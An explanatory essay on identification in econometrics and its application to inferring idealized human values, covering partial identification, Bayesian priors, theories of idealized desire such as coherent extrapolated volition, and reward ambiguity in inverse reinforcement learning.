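# Is an idealized human value target identified by any observable data?

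## What does it mean for data to identify something?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Many of its proposals give the system an idealized target, which is what a person or group would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Nobody can observe this target directly, so a designer would have to infer it from something observable, such as people's choices, interview answers or brain activity. That inference can fail because there is too little data, in which case collecting more will help. It can also fail because several different targets would fit the data equally well, however much of the same kind was collected.

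Economists have distinguished estimation from identification since the 1940s. Estimation means learning a quantity, with some error, from a finite sample. Identification concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would fix the quantity uniquely. The vocabulary has since grown, and Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, found more than two dozen terms containing "identification". He argued that there is one basic idea, which is that a quantity is identified if you would know it once you knew the entire population that the data come from. Some of the other terms describe milder problems. "Weak identification", for instance, is a difficulty with finite samples that goes away once the sample is large enough, so it is a problem of estimation.

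### From observations to what produced them

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the classic statement of this separation in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), which divides inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution that generated them, meaning how often each possible observation would occur in the long run. The second goes from that distribution to the structure behind it, which for Koopmans meant the equations that describe how buyers and sellers behave. Larger samples make the first step more accurate. To isolate the second, Koopmans assumed the distribution was known exactly, which no finite sample allows, and asked what would still be unknown.

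In his opening example, quite a lot. Take a market for one good, with simple numbers put in. Buyers purchase $q = 10 - p + u$ units at price $p$, and sellers supply $q = 2 + p + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are random shifts that average zero. An observer sees only the price and quantity at which the two sides meet, period after period. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations and blends them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives

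$$q = 7\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}p + u',$$

and the prankster presents this as demand. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives $q = 5.2 + 0.2p + v'$, which he presents as supply. Both forgeries slope the right way. Every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair of equations also satisfies the false pair, so no number of observations can expose him. Yet the two pairs disagree about something a policymaker would care about: whether a price rise of one dollar, with nothing else shifting demand, cuts purchases by a whole unit or by a third of one.

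An added assumption can distinguish the true demand equation from a blend of the supply and demand equations. Suppose rainfall affects how much farmers supply at a given price but not how much buyers want. Any blend that contains some of the supply equation then includes rainfall, so it can't be the demand equation. The demand curve is therefore identified, provided that rain really does affect supply, but the supply curve still isn't. Identifying the demand curve this way depends heavily on the claim that rainfall doesn't affect buyers. Koopmans pointed out that an economist can test such a claim when the equation is identified without it, but here the equation is not. An identifying assumption is one that narrows the possibilities in this way and that the data in question cannot fully test.

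The general definitions came a year later, from Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. Think of a hypothesis as a complete account of how the data arise. Each hypothesis $h$ then generates exactly one distribution of observations, $P_h$. The reverse need not hold, because two hypotheses may generate the same distribution, and in that case they are observationally equivalent: they predict exactly the same data, and no amount of it tells them apart. Now let $g(h)$ be some feature of the hypothesis, such as the slope of the demand curve. The feature is identified if, among all the hypotheses that the assumptions allow,

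$$P_h = P_{h'} \quad \text{implies} \quad g(h) = g(h').$$

Data identify a feature when hypotheses that differ in that feature always predict different data distributions. Identification is therefore a property of the map from hypotheses to data distributions, and one can often study that map before collecting any data.

The definition applies to each feature separately. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, gives a simple example. Suppose the only data are measurements whose average equals $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. If the average is 3, the two numbers might be 5 and 2, or 105 and 102. The data identify the difference but neither number. Adding the assumption that the second number is three times the first determines both ($-1.5$ and $-4.5$). A different assumption would have produced a different pair from the same data, just as precisely.

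### A survey with missing answers

Identification can be partial, but for most of the twentieth century econometricians treated it as a matter of yes or no. The economist Charles Manski did much to change this, and his standard example is a survey that some people don't answer.

Suppose researchers put a yes-or-no question to 1,000 people. Of these, 700 answer, and 420 of the 700 say yes. What share of the whole group would say yes? Among those who answered it is 60%, but 300 people are missing. If all of them would have said no, the share is 420 out of 1,000, or 42%. If all of them would have said yes, it is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. With no further assumptions, any share between 42% and 72% is possible. The same arithmetic in general form is

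$$P(\text{yes}) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{answers})\,P(\text{answers}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{silent})\,P(\text{silent}).$$

The survey gives every term on the right except $P(\text{yes} \mid \text{silent})$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest and highest possible values therefore differ by $P(\text{silent})$, the share who didn't answer.

If the survey went to a million people, with the same response rate and the same split, the margin of sampling error for those who answer would shrink from about 3.6 percentage points to about 0.1. The gap between 42% and 72% would stay at 30 points, because 300,000 answers would now be missing. As Manski (2026) stresses in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, problems of this sort call for better data rather than more data of the same kind. Sending someone to the homes of the 300 people who didn't answer the original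 survey would help.

The interval from 42% to 72% is the identified set, which contains all the values consistent with unlimited data of this kind and the stated assumptions. A quantity is point identified if this set contains a single value, and partially identified if it contains more than one value but is smaller than the full range of possibilities. Some papers, such as *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* (Kline and Tamer, 2022), use the term more loosely. They let "an identified set" include values that the data and assumptions exclude but that nobody has yet proved are excluded, and reserve "sharp" for the set without such values. Partial identification can be useful. This survey cannot establish whether a majority would say yes, but it rules out a share of 80%.

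Whether partial identification is informative depends on the case. If the survey had asked about income, which has no ceiling, even one missing person in a hundred could in principle make the average arbitrarily high, so the data would give no upper bound. The survey avoids this problem only because it estimates a share, which must lie between 0 and 100%. At the other extreme, *Bounding MrP* (2026) deals with a method for estimating opinion in small regions when detailed census tables are missing. It reports the whole range of estimates that the available tables allow. For Swiss referendums and American attitudes to same-sex marriage, that range was narrow, though getting a single number still requires an added assumption.

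Data can also be complete but measure the wrong quantity. In an example of Lewbel's, a researcher knows exactly what share of their budgets people spend on food but wants to know the share they spend on clothing. If food takes 30%, clothing could take anywhere from 0% to 70%, even though no responses are missing. This is probably the closer analogy for idealized targets, since people's choices today are evidence about something related to the target, and perhaps not about the target itself.

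### What assumptions buy

In the survey, a researcher might be willing to assume that the share of yes answers among nonrespondents would be within 10 points of the observed 60%, so between 50% and 70%. The share for the whole group is then at least $0.42 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 57\%$ and at most $0.42 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 63\%$. This narrows the range from 30 points to 6, and if the assumption is true, a majority for yes is certain. If the researcher also assumes that nonrespondents would say yes at the same rate as respondents, the share for the whole group is exactly 60%.

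| Assumption about the silent 300 | Share of yes in the whole group |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 72% |
| No more inclined to yes than respondents | 42% to 60% |
| Within 10 points of respondents | 57% to 63% |
| Same as respondents | 60% |

The returned questionnaires can't favor one row over another because, as Koopmans and Reiersol explain, an assumption can be tested only if it rules out some distribution of observations that would otherwise have been possible. The assumption of a 10-point limit rules out none, since whatever the share among respondents, the share among nonrespondents could be within 10 points of it.

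Pollsters routinely make the strongest of these assumptions, at least within demographic groups, and it can greatly affect their estimates. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) reanalyzes a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Callers tried more than 113,000 American voters, and 1,532 (about 1.4%) responded. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, and widen the margin to cover the worst case for them, the estimate becomes 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points, which rules out almost nothing. If we instead assume that support for Trump among nonrespondents was between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate is 49.5% plus or minus 5.1 points, so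 the same responses no longer show him ahead.

Relying on assumptions is legitimate, since every inference needs them and some are very well supported. But stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Koopmans and Reiersol held that a researcher should choose assumptions from prior knowledge of the subject, perhaps also for simplicity, and never because they make the interesting quantity identifiable. The temptation to choose them for that reason is strong when a project needs a single answer to proceed, as a project to give an AI system a goal might.

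Combining sources is often an easier way to narrow the set. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records separately place the survival rate under some treatment between 40% and 70%, between 20% and 60%, and between 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three groups of patients, it has to lie in all three ranges, so between 50% and 60%. The third clinician's range supplies the lower limit, even though it is the widest. But equal rates across the groups are an assumption too, and if it fails, the combined range may be wrong even when all three original ranges are correct.

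### Why a prior does not close the gap

Bayesian reasoning doesn't solve this problem. Bayesians assign a probability to every hypothesis before seeing the data (the prior) and revise it afterwards (the posterior), so they always end up with definite probabilities, whether or not the data identify anything.

Take two hypotheses about the survey. Both hold that 70% of people answer and that 60% of those say yes. According to the first, half of the silent would say yes, which makes 57% overall. According to the second, 70% of them would, which makes 63%. Bayes' rule for comparing the two, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets it out, is

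$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{first hypothesis})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{second hypothesis})}.$$

The two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, so any set of questionnaires is equally probable under both, and the fraction is exactly 1. Someone who starts with 3 to 1 odds in favor of the first hypothesis will still have 3 to 1 odds however many questionnaires they see.

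A Bayesian can still learn something about the silent. Suppose Ann was confident from the start that the silent resemble the people who answer, while Bob was confident that they lean the opposite way. When the 60% comes in, Ann raises her estimate for the silent and Bob lowers his. They learned only the 60% from the survey. Their priors determined what it implied about the silent, and a million more questionnaires would not bring them any closer together. *The Bayesian Way* states the general rule that once you hold fixed the part of the unknown that the data identify, beliefs about the rest stay where the prior put them.

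Rival hypotheses are often whole families with free parameters, such as two causal accounts of the same pair of variables. Even when two families are equivalent, the odds between them can move at first, because one family's prior may have put more weight on the parameter values that turn out to fit the data. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) shows that, for one such pair, the odds settle at a constant that depends only on the priors and need not be 1 to 1. A researcher could therefore finish at 9 to 1 after a vast amount of data and mistake that for a discovery, when a colleague with different priors would have finished at 1 to 9.

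A prior may still help someone who has to act while several candidates remain, but using it this way doesn't establish which candidate is true.

### The same question about values

Applying these tools to human values requires three more terms. A reward function assigns numerical scores to situations and actions to represent what an agent wants. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, tries to infer a reward function from observed behavior. In IRL, Koopmans's first step is to infer the policy from records of behavior, with an error that shrinks as the records grow, and the second is to infer the reward function from the policy. With unlimited data, only the second step is in doubt.

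Even if the policy already predicts what people do, the second step matters for predicting what happens after a change. Koopmans made this point about markets. He argued that the distribution of past observations is enough for prediction as long as the structure stays the same, but that predicting the effects of a change, such as a new income tax, requires knowing which parts of the structure it alters and which it leaves alone. An idealized target involves such a change, since it concerns what people would want after their information and reasoning had improved. The question is whether any kind of data about people, in unlimited supply and combined with defensible assumptions, would shrink the identified set to the single reward function that describes what they would want after that improvement.

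## What exactly is the idealized target?

We can write the idealized target as $D(h)$, where $h$ is a complete account of one person, including how that person would react to things that have never happened to them. $D$ is an idealization procedure, a rule for which improvements to make to the person, in what order, and when to stop. The output $D(h)$ might be a reward function or a ranking of possible futures. This output must be defined before we can ask whether data identify it, like the slope of the demand curve in Koopmans's example.

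*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), gives an easy case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. If $D$ corrects that belief and asks Fred again, the output is box B, and hardly anyone would deny that this is what Fred really wants. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code this Fred would want a powerful AI to run. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expected different possible futures of the same Fred to produce different AIs. He also pointed out that calling a process an extrapolation of someone's wishes doesn't make it one, since the same label could be put on a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

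### Undefined, unidentified or unaffordable

A designer who can't find out $D(h)$ might face any of three problems. One is that the target is undefined, because there is no fact about what $h$ would want. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks what a rock would value if it had full information, a question that no research on rocks could answer. With people, the more common trouble is that the description of $D$ is too vague to determine a single answer.

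The target can also be defined but not identified. Carlsmith imagines Denny, who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that donating the money to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation. Let $D$ be the procedure of having Denny imagine those lives vividly and then choose. On one account of Denny, he would donate, and on another he would still buy the piano. Each account gives $D$ a definite output, but nothing he has said or done so far can show which account is true.

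Finally, the target can be identified but impractical to estimate. If $D$ requires a thousand years of thought, a complete description of Denny might determine the result, but nobody could work it out in practice. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about inferring what people care about from their behavior, deliberately sets this difficulty aside. It accepts a definition of the target even if finding the answer would require infinite computing power or asking a person unlimited questions.

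More computing power can help if the target takes too much computation to find, and better data or an added assumption can help if the existing data don't identify it. If the target is undefined, none of these will help, and somebody has to decide what the question means.

### Filling in D

Philosophers reached this problem well before AI researchers did, while trying to say what makes a life go well for the person living it. The simplest desire-based answer is that something is good for me if I want it. This fails when, for example, I want a drug because I don't know its long-term effects. Full-information theories instead appeal to what I would want if I knew the relevant facts. In one version, *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for confronting a desire repeatedly and vividly with the relevant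 information.

Defining a person's good by what their informed self desires causes trouble. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the example of an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. It hardly follows that the laborer would benefit from a hard theorem to prove. Peter Railton's 1986 definition therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. On this definition, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed and free of errors in thinking and in choosing means to his ends.

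Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, coherent extrapolated volition, changes more about the person. The target is what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would have $D$ reduce the hatred and find that Fred no longer wants Steve dead, even though Fred may have had no false beliefs about Steve. (The "coherent" part concerns combining many people's wishes, which is a further problem.) Yudkowsky didn't assume a single output for each person. He used "spread" for how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the present person. When spread and muddle get too high, he wanted the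 AI to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. Researchers still discuss the proposal. Kazeev and Phan (2026) want AI held to a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and in *Position* they list the limits of coherent extrapolated volition among the objections they have to address.

In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining the target as the output of an idealized deliberation. A particular person would get a safe environment and as much time and computing power as they liked, and whatever reward function they eventually wrote down would be the target. This specifies fewer improvements in advance than Yudkowsky's list does, and the person deliberating chooses the rest. *What is ambitious value learning?* calls this approach "indirect normativity" and counts it as an attempt at a definition that we need not be able to compute.

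### Can one person compare all the lives open to her?

In the mid-1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that full information may be impossible. Knowing everything about my options includes knowing what each would be like for me, and some experiences rule out others. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example of first kisses. An adviser who had already had many kisses could no longer experience one the way someone who has never kissed anybody would.

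Rosati's argument concerns character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. Each life takes a different sort of person to appreciate it fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality remained to prefer one. Sobel considered a remedy in which the adviser lives each life in turn, forgetting it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike having lived it, and the process might drive the adviser mad.

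Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against Railton's definition as it stands. Norlin is less convinced, because he reads Rosati as showing that an ideal adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that the objection applies only to definitions that require complete knowledge, and not to a definition that requires everything the person is capable of knowing.

Norlin's narrower definition probably rescues the theory, but it changes $D$. What someone is capable of knowing depends on how long they have and who teaches them, so the definition has to specify both. Alternatively, several copies of the person could each live one life and then argue or vote about the results, so that no single mind has to hold everything. Carlsmith complains that advocates of such schemes rarely specify the voting rules. These rules are also part of $D$, and different rules can produce different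 winners.

### The same information in a different order

An idealization is path dependent if the result depends on the order in which the improvements arrive, even when every path includes all of them. As a toy model, suppose Maya gives equality a weight between 0 and 1, and gives liberty the rest. She begins at 0.5. Argument A moves her halfway from her current weight toward 1, and argument B moves her halfway toward 0. If she hears A first, she goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375, so she ends up giving liberty more weight. If she hears B first, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625, so she ends up giving equality more weight.

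Hearing the arguments again doesn't settle Maya's view. If they keep alternating, she eventually moves back and forth between one third and two thirds, so her final view depends on when the discussion stops. Averaging the results of the two original orders gives 0.5, her starting point, which neither informed Maya believes.

"What Maya would want if she had heard both arguments" doesn't specify one output, and more data wouldn't help because nothing about Maya is unknown in this example. Specifying the order in which she hears the arguments would make $D(h)$ definite, but we would then need a reason to choose that order over the other.

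Researchers often deal with order effects by varying the order, as Sobel would to test which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleans her palate between samples, and her tastes hardly change during the test. Rosati's point about lives applies here, because years of sympathetic attention to others may change a person's preferences in a way that eating licorice ice cream does not. When the order of experiences changes the preferences themselves, there may be no underlying preference for a better test to uncover.

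How much of this would survive careful reflection is an open empirical question, and experiments on deliberation are relevant to it. Carlsmith notes that ordinary lives are full of such contingency, as when you meet someone who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her and start reading Seneca. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant thought he would obviously have different values if he had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer rather than after. He still hoped that the order of new arguments would rarely make something he now considers very important completely unimportant to him. That would be much milder path dependence than Maya's.

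### No privileged procedure

Carlsmith argues more broadly that many idealization procedures are available and nothing singles one out. He considers several possible sources of a privileged procedure.

Full information is the most attractive candidate, because a person who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But people also have conflicting values, and information may not be enough to resolve the conflict. Philosophers often recommend adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together, but this leaves open how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. In science one can ask which balance leads to true theories, but if the procedure itself makes its output correct, there is no independent answer to check the output against. In an example of Shemmer's, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion, but with the same information he would have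 been equally reasonable not to convert.

It can also be unclear whether something is information or manipulation. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and direct logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If $D$ includes reading the book, she'll think it showed her something true about life; otherwise, she'll go on regarding it as brainwashing.

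The obvious alternative is to let people's actual attitudes determine the procedure. One proposal in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* was to first learn how a person wants to live while working out their values, then learn the values only from lives of that kind. But people may be as torn about procedures as about anything else. Carlsmith suspects that someone's choice between them could depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast. This approach also leaves no way to correct people's present attitudes about procedures. Some people might choose a process that fixed their beliefs early and kept out information that would have changed their minds.

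Perhaps the right procedure is the one people would choose after idealization, but then one has to specify which idealization. Requiring that people endorse a procedure after undergoing it doesn't narrow the options much. Someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Carlsmith concludes that such self-endorsement is too easy to achieve. This matters for Yudkowsky's plan, which would first use $D$ to find out what procedure people would prefer to $D$. He acknowledged that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different self-consistent end points, though he thought they might also converge.

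A comment under Carlsmith's essay recommends small steps, each of which the person at the previous step would approve, starting with mundane ones such as removing the threat of a catastrophe. This looks like the most promising way to avoid the circularity, since it rules out a sudden jump to worshipping paperclips, but it doesn't make $D$ unique. The commenter conceded that even the early steps involve value judgments, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

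### Why idealize at all?

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever her watch showed, a fresh battery couldn't make the reading more correct. Enoch applied this to the view that desires are what make things good. If improving people's desires is meant to bring them closer to the correct values, those values must exist independently of the desires. If no such values exist, he saw no reason within the theory to prefer improved desires to actual ones. But judging what is good by actual desires gives hopeless results in cases like Fred's diamond.

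Sobel replied that there are independent facts to get right, namely what the options are actually like. Fred asked for box A because he had a false picture of what was in it. A desire based on an accurate picture is more truly a desire for its object, so a theory that bases a person's good on desires has its own reason to prefer informed ones. This also gives a test for choosing $D$, since an improvement qualifies if it gives the person a more accurate understanding of the options.

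The test works well for factual errors, and for Denny too, because Sobel counts vivid acquaintance as part of an accurate understanding. It is less useful when a person's values conflict with each other. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it fine to buy the suit instead of donating to save a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. Giovanni may understand both situations perfectly and still have to give up one of the three beliefs. Sobel's test also doesn't obviously justify removing Fred's hatred of Steve. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on such changes, so it needs a further defense. Sobel accepts that even for information, his rationale weakens to the extent that nobody could accurately picture every option. He raised this objection to full information himself in the 1990s.

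Enoch made an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary notion of value instead of analyzing it. An AI designer is arguably in the same position, because the designer has to choose a target but doesn't have to show that it is what people ordinarily mean by value. If so, $D$ is partly the designer's decision, and data about people can't be expected to determine it fully.

### Keeping what reasonable procedures share

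Defenders of idealization can hope that almost any sensible way of learning and reflecting would lead Maya to the same values, so that the exact order wouldn't matter. Carlsmith allows that this may be true, but nobody has shown it. Hoping that everyone would arrive at the same values is even more ambitious. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that disagreement in society hides a single objective that everyone's better self would endorse.

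A more cautious reply accepts that the procedures disagree and keeps what they have in common. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of reasonable procedures. For a person $h$, the target is then the set of outputs

$$\{D(h) : D \in \mathcal{D}\},$$

and one future is definitely better than another for $h$ if every output in the set ranks it higher. Suppose that one procedure scores a future rich in art at 8, one rich in science at 6, and one devoted to eating bricks at 1. Another scores them 5, 9 and 0. There is no fact about whether art beats science, but both beat bricks. Carlsmith finds it plausible that his possible idealized selves would agree on a good deal of this sort, and that any of them would make a better world than he would if he had to act without further reflection. Plenty of useful concepts are vague, after all. There really are bald people, even though nobody can say exactly how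 much hair is too much.

This seems the best of the replies because it doesn't depend on convergence, but it does depend on which procedures are in $\mathcal{D}$. Adding a procedure can only remove shared verdicts, and a single procedure that ends up favoring bricks would remove the verdict against them. Excluding that procedure because of its conclusion would assume the answer. Following the majority of procedures instead would require weighting them, and the weights would act like a prior that no data can correct.

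The set of outputs resembles the identified set from the survey with missing answers, except that it can remain even when $h$ is known completely. If the data also leave a set $H$ of possible accounts of the person, the candidates become

$$\{D(h) : D \in \mathcal{D},\ h \in H\}.$$

Better data can shrink $H$, but shrinking $\mathcal{D}$ requires a better definition. Some conclusions may hold across both sets. For example, Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, and educated versions of him might design very different AIs, but we can still safely say he wouldn't want the solar system turned into paperclips.

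## What do a rational agent's choices reveal about its goals?

Suppose a person already knows everything relevant and never reasons badly, so she needs no idealization. $D(h)$ is then her present reward function, and an observer has to infer it from what she does. Suppose the observer also knows exactly how she turns goals into choices, and has watched her long enough to be certain of her policy. This is the easiest possible case for IRL, but even here more than one reward function usually fits her policy.

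The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ is worth $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. The Q-value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves optimally afterward. A perfectly rational agent always takes an action with the highest Q-value.

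### One policy, many goals

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action has a higher Q-value than the one it chooses. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The solutions usually form a whole region, which always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal when nothing is rewarded.

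*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a less extreme example. An agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and go through y whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations predict the same route from every starting square.

Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" and suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This rule lets an algorithm select a reward function, but the observed behavior fits the rejected candidates just as well.

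An assumption about how an agent chooses between equally good actions can rule out the zero reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agent takes each of them some of the time. Someone who valued nothing would then take every available action some of the time, so a person who never takes certain actions must value something, though many other reward functions could still explain their choices.

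### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada described a family of changes to the reward function that never affect which policies are optimal. They start from a potential $\Phi$, which can assign any number to each state, and define

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. The agent gets a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for entering $s'$ and pays $\Phi(s')$ on the following step. After one step of discounting, the payment exactly cancels the bonus. Over an endless plan everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts, so all the plans available there shift by the same amount.

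In a world with two states, A and B, an agent can stay where it is or move to the other state. Its true reward is 1 for each step that stays in A and 0 otherwise. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$ |
| Move from A to B | 0 | $0 + 9 - 0 = 9$ |
| Stay in B | 0 | $0 + 9 - 10 = -1$ |
| Move from B to A | 0 | $0 + 0 - 10 = -10$ |

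From A, staying forever is worth 10 under either reward function. Moving to B for good is worth 0 under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, it brings 9 immediately and then $-1$ per step, which discounts to $-9$, so the total is also 0. An observer who sees the agent stay in A therefore has no reason to prefer either column of the table.

Suppose a designer has learned the rewards in the shaped column and gives them to a system that discounts at $\gamma = 0.5$. Under the true reward, staying in A is worth 2 and moving to B for good is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, staying is still worth 2, but moving is worth $9 - 1 = 8$. The system therefore moves to B and stays there, whereas the original agent would stay in A at that discount factor.

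Watching the original agent at both discount factors would have excluded this shaped reward, because the original agent stays in A at $\gamma = 0.5$, but other shaped rewards would have remained possible. If we set $\Phi(B)$ to $x$ instead of 10, then at $\gamma = 0.5$ an agent starting in B gets $1 - x$ by going to A and staying there, and $-0.2x$ by remaining in B. It goes to A, as the original agent does, whenever $x$ is below 1.25. All of those shaped rewards fit a perfectly rational agent's choices at both discount factors.

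### What mistakes reveal

A perfectly rational agent's choices show which action is best but not by how much. Many IRL methods assume instead that the agent is noisily rational, so that it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the usual formula,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the agent is. Taking logarithms shows that the policy reveals the exact difference in Q-value between any two actions in the same state.

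Economists had arrived at essentially the same formula from a different assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists usually assume people always choose the best option but respond partly to passing influences an observer can't see, so their choices look random from outside. Whether people actually err in this pattern is a separate question. For now, we assume that they do and that the observer knows it.

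In the two-state world, let $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. From A, staying is worth 10, while moving is worth at most 8.1, which the agent gets by coming straight back. It therefore stays 87% of the time, and the shaped reward with $\Phi(B) = 1$ predicts the same rate. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the true reward predicts that it stays 82% of the time and the shaped reward predicts 75%. The noisy agent's choices at $\gamma = 0.5$ therefore distinguish the two reward functions, which a perfectly rational agent's choices would not have done.

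With only one discount factor and one environment, noise isn't enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains open. (Their version of the noisy agent also allows for its own future noise when it plans, which doesn't change what an observer can learn.) Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. They prove that exactly one reward function both produces the observed policy and makes $v(s)$ the total value of being in state $s$:

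$$f(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and so $n$ numbers remain free. In the two-state world, the observer has two probabilities from which to infer four rewards.

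If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, divided by $\beta$. This describes an agent for whom the future always looks worthless, so she chooses each action for its own sake. Every noisily rational planner's choices could therefore equally have come from an agent who ignores the future. For example, if a woman goes to the dentist twice a year, her choices are consistent with caring about her teeth or with enjoying the visits themselves. The difference matters for an idealized target because learning of a pill that prevents tooth decay would lead her to stop going only if she went for the sake of her teeth.

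Economists often close the gap with an identifying assumption. They choose one action, called an anchor, and claim to know its reward in every state. If the observer of the two-state world assumes that moving is always worth 0, he can work out the remaining rewards, and in this case they are correct. If he instead assumes that moving is worth 9 from A and $-10$ from B, he gets the rewards in the shaped column of the table. Rawat and Rust stress that a model with the wrong anchor still fits the behavior perfectly.

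Algorithms that return a single reward function rely on something similar. econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for a software package, describes several. IQ-Learn, a popular method, fits behavior equally well with any shaped version of its reward function, and a penalty term picks one. AIRL can recover the reward up to an added constant, but the argument requires that rewards depend only on the state, that actions have deterministic outcomes, and that states are sufficiently connected.

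### What other kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues extended this analysis to several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each. Besides shaping, they describe a second change to rewards that choices can't reveal, which they call redistribution. Suppose a bus takes its passengers to the beach or the museum with equal probability. A passenger has to board before she knows where the bus will go, so only the average reward affects her choice. That average is the same whether both destinations have a reward of 1 or the beach has 2 and the museum has 0.

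They also studied comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two examples of behavior, and choices between lotteries, where each option is a set of possible histories with known probabilities.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What Skalse and colleagues prove it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Policy of a perfectly rational agent who takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
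| Policy of a noisily rational agent | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of short segments of behavior | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for steps that can never be reached |
| Error-free comparisons of short segments | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, almost everything except their order |
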